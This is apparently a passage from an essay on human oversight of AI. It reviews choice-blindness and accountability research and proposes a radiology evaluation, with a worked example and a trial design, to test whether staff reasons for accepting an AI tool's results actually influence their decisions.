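It also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), researchers asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the samples, and then asked the shoppers to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed at most a third of the switches overall, and at most half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

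The experiment closest to AI oversight is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. They had to justify ten of their choices, and in four of those ten, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. The reasons they gave after unnoticed swaps were no different in length or timing from those they gave for their real choices. One person had picked an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the screen instead showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as "specific and accurate".

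People who don't object may still have noticed a swap. Forty percent of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though they hadn't objected to any case. Some participants also wrote reasons that fitted their original choice better than the one on the screen. A junior radiologist might likewise notice that an official record is wrong and not dare to say so.

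None of these experiments tested professionals defending decisions in their own field. People seem to notice more changes to their answers when they care about the subject. In an experiment on moral attitudes that Wu cites, participants detected between a third and a half of the changes. A radiologist who has studied a scan for five minutes may do better still. The experiments show that an examiner can't tell from a fluent, confident answer whether the reasons in it influenced the decision, but they don't show that people's reasons for their real decisions are usually false.

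### When accountability improves decisions

The main argument for expecting improvement is that people take more care over a decision they may have to explain. Researchers have tested this with automated systems, using the kind of task Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times, although they had been told that the instruments were always right.

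Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then found that students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had a less encouraging result with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may already feel so responsible that another demand for an explanation adds little. That could be true of radiologists too, so the result with students is weak evidence that rehearsals would help a hospital.

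Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, because someone who has already committed to a decision tends to defend it. They also must not know what their audience thinks, because they could save effort by adopting its view. The audience has to be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

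In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list some of the harmful effects of accountability that researchers have found. Accountable people can become defensive, put more resources into a failing course of action, give weight to irrelevant details, or avoid risk indiscriminately.

Asking people to justify a decision they have already made may make them more convinced it was right. If the clinical lead who bought the haemorrhage detector asks a radiologist why they accepted its result, the radiologist knows what the lead wants to hear and has a decision to defend. They may leave the session more convinced that accepting the result was right. A hospital can reduce this risk by telling staff in advance that they may be asked about any future case, and by using an examiner whose opinion of the tool staff don't know. It can also make clear that "I would decide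 differently now" is an acceptable answer.

Tetlock and Mellers also compare holding people accountable for their process, meaning how they reach decisions, with holding them accountable for outcomes. Process accountability can become a ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous. Outcome accountability can be unfair when events are beyond people's control, and people can manipulate the results. For example, managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A rehearsal examines process, so a hospital that judged its rehearsals only by the quality of the explanations could fail to notice that they had become a ritual. The hospital also needs to measure whether staff catch more faults.

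### Writing a reason for each AI suggestion

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people judge AI advice better when they have to justify accepting or rejecting it. Students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and an AI model gave them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or a wrong interpretation of possible results. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a reason each time.

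| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

The small rise in rejections of sound suggestions could be chance, so the students who wrote reasons were not just more suspicious of the AI. If rejected flaws count as detections and rejected sound suggestions as false alarms, their sensitivity was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the other students.

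Requiring students to give reasons improved their decisions, even though the reasons were often poor. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave vague approval such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's own argument for the change. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary", which doesn't show that they had seen what was wrong.

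Tao and colleagues note that their design can't show why the requirement worked. Among students who did not accept all eight suggestions, those who wrote reasons took a median of about five minutes to review them, compared with two minutes for the others, so the extra time alone might have helped. In an online experiment by Isler et al. (2020), reported in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, asking people to justify their answers improved their performance on reasoning problems, but making them wait before answering did not. This suggests that extra time alone is not enough.

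The students wrote their reasons while they were deciding, and nobody tested them again. The experiment is therefore good evidence for making reviewers write down reasons during their normal work. It is much weaker evidence for rehearsals, which improve decisions only if the benefit lasts once people are back at work and nobody is asking them to explain.

### A proposed evaluation

The evaluation below is a proposal. It combines methods from these experiments, and no organisation has yet tried it as a whole.

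1. *Record reasons before the outcome is known.* The radiologist writes a sentence or two when making the decision, and the software adds the time.
2. *Include cases where the AI is wrong.* The test team mixes planted errors with correct results, so that the radiologist can't pass by always defending the tool or always criticising it.
3. *Change the stated reason.* Some weeks later, the radiologist gets a similar scan without the feature they cited, and another in which the tool gives the opposite result. If the reason had influence, the decision should change when the reason disappears.
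4. *Ask about a decision the person did not make.* One of the records in the session is false, and the test team notes whether the radiologist objects.
5. *Allow no AI help for part of the test.* The radiologist prepares some answers with the usual software and others without it. A large difference in quality suggests that the software is supplying the reasoning.
6. *Use independent raters.* Two people from outside the department mark each answer separately, without knowing the diagnosis or which record is false.

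Using false records deceives staff, so the hospital should get their agreement beforehand to occasional false records, use them only for test cases, and reveal them at the end of the session. Wu's participants likewise received a full explanation and could withdraw their data. A hospital that considers even this too damaging to trust could openly ask radiologists to argue for the opposite of their decisions. This would test the raters, though not whether radiologists notice a false record. If raters give invented reasons the same marks as real ones, the hospital can learn little from those marks about what influenced a decision.

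The hospital also has to check that the raters agree with each other by more than chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each pass 30 of 40 answers and agree on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Two raters who each passed 75% of answers at random would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.6, which is moderate agreement and probably too low for decisions about someone's job.

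Narrow questions are easier to rate reliably. In Wu's experiment, two AI raters agreed perfectly on whether a participant had objected to a swap. It was harder to tell which of the two chatbot answers a participant's reasons described, and a second review changed 13 of those classifications. "Did the radiologist open the earlier scan before deciding?" is likewise a better question for a rater than "Was the explanation convincing?"

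### One case from start to finish

In an invented case, a test scan appears in a radiologist's queue at 22:10. The patient, aged 79, had a small bleed next to an old calcium deposit, and both look bright on a scan. The test team has attached an incorrect result of "no bleed". Six minutes later, the radiologist accepts the result and writes: "No bleed. Bright spot is old calcification, also on earlier scan."

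On Thursday the radiologist, who still doesn't know the diagnosis, has 30 minutes to justify the decision without AI help. The answer takes 18 minutes and contains four statements that the raters can check: the radiologist studied the scan for about five minutes, opened the earlier scan before deciding, saw a bright spot in the same place on both, and knew that the tool had reported no bleed. All four match the logs and images. Both raters give the reasoning four points out of five.

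In the same session, the radiologist explains a decision from another test case. The record shows that the radiologist overruled the tool, but they had accepted its result. The radiologist doesn't object, and explains that the spot was too bright to be calcium. Both raters give this answer four points as well, so a score of four isn't evidence that the stated reason influenced the decision.

Over the next month the radiologist gets two altered cases. In one, the earlier scan shows no calcium deposit and the tool reports no bleed. If the comparison had mattered, the radiologist should now doubt the result, but they accept it again. In the other, the spot is identical on both scans and the tool reports a bleed. The radiologist reports a bleed too. Both decisions agree with the tool and go against the comparison the radiologist had given as their reason.

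| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 18 minutes of the 30 allowed | Pass |
| Accuracy | All four statements match the records | Pass |
| Influence | Both altered decisions followed the tool | Provisional fail |
| Improvement | One case can't show it | No result |

The hospital should not combine these results into one score, because a quick and accurate account would then make up for a reason that had no influence. In this case the radiologist also missed a bleed, which neither pass shows.

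The fail is provisional because it rests on only two altered cases. Even with ten, if the decision changed with the stated reason in three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The results become useful when the hospital combines them across the department. If most radiologists' decisions follow the tool, the hospital could have them read each scan before seeing the tool's result.

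### Coaching and eloquence

Once staff know how the raters mark, they can practise giving answers that score well. Some of this coaching is useful. A radiologist who starts opening earlier scans because examiners always ask about them has become more careful. Coaching is a problem when it changes only what people say, for example if the radiologist learns to mention earlier scans without looking at them. In that case, the logs would show that the scans weren't opened. The altered cases are harder to coach for because the radiologist has to make different decisions when the facts change, which is the skill the hospital wants to teach.

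Raters can also mistake eloquence for understanding. A confident speaker may get better marks than a colleague who understands the scan equally well but is nervous or working in a second language. The hospital could have someone reduce each answer to a plain list of claims before the raters see it, and let radiologists point at the scan instead of describing it.

A polished explanation can be a warning sign. Barrett and colleagues use the term *pathological coherence* for accounts that are coherent because someone has left out inconvenient facts. They suggest asking whether the account excludes such facts, takes other explanations seriously and plays down dissent. A rater could ask the radiologist in the example what a small fresh bleed beside the calcium deposit would have looked like. Raters should also have the AI's output in front of them so they can recognize answers that only repeat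 it, as some of the answers from Tao and colleagues' students did. Such answers are no evidence of independent thought.

### A trial of whether rehearsal helps

Evaluating individual cases cannot show that rehearsal helps, because that requires a comparison with people who did not rehearse. Tetlock and Mellers argued for introducing accountability systems through controlled field trials, but such trials are rare even for popular measures. Organisations often hear that accountability reduces discrimination, yet the first workplace field experiment to test this was *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026).

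To test rehearsals, researchers could recruit radiology teams that use the same haemorrhage detector and randomly assign half of them to rehearsals. The other teams would spend the same number of hours on ordinary training, such as lectures and practice cases, so that extra time and attention couldn't explain a difference. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues who share a shift would talk about the rehearsals. Each team would have a monthly session for six months, since Crafa and Scantamburlo expect moral exercises to have a real effect only as a regular practice.

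Six months after the last session, the researchers count how many planted errors each team catches during normal work. The people who plant the errors and score the responses don't know which teams rehearsed. The researchers publish their plan beforehand, including the main measure, so they can't later choose whichever result looks best.

The trial has to be large. Suppose that teams with ordinary training catch 70% of planted errors, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% at the usual level of statistical significance. If every error were independent, each group would need about 290:

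7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

But results from the same team are not independent, because its members share habits, equipment and managers. With 100 planted errors per team and a modest within-team correlation of 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the required number of errors by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. Each group then needs roughly 1,730 errors and so 18 teams, for 36 teams in all. If each team has five radiologists, each would see 20 planted errors, which takes about 67 shifts at the earlier rate of one scan in 200.

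The researchers must also count false alarms, because the rehearsed teams might catch more errors simply by becoming more suspicious. Tetlock and Mellers similarly warn that accountability may only change which errors people tolerate.

A third group of 18 teams could write a reason for each decision during the measurement period without ever rehearsing. This would show whether rehearsals add anything to the simpler requirement that worked for Tao and colleagues' students.

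With two groups and two-hour sessions, the training would take 2,160 hours of radiologists' time. Reading 3,600 scans with planted errors and the same number with correct results, at five minutes each, would take another 600 hours. One hospital could not run a study this large, but a network of hospitals, the tool's vendor or a regulator might. After the study, each hospital could work out whether to continue the sessions. Monthly two-hour sessions for five radiologists take 120 hours a year. If the tool makes 100 errors a year at that hospital and rehearsing raises detection from 70% to 80%, the radiologists catch ten more errors, or one for every 12 hours of training. Twelve hours is well worth spending to catch a missed brain bleed, but probably too long for a clumsy sentence in a discharge letter. The sessions add even less time if they replace training that the hospital would have run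 anyway.

A result for radiologists might not apply to other overseers. Langer and colleagues point out that overseeing an autonomous vehicle may require long periods of vigilance, while people who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. Practice in giving reasons seems more likely to help with overseeing hiring than with overseeing a vehicle.

If the trial found no improvement, a hospital might still hold rehearsals to help it give a patient's family a prompt and accurate answer, but it could no longer cite them as evidence that its radiologists catch more of the tool's mistakes.
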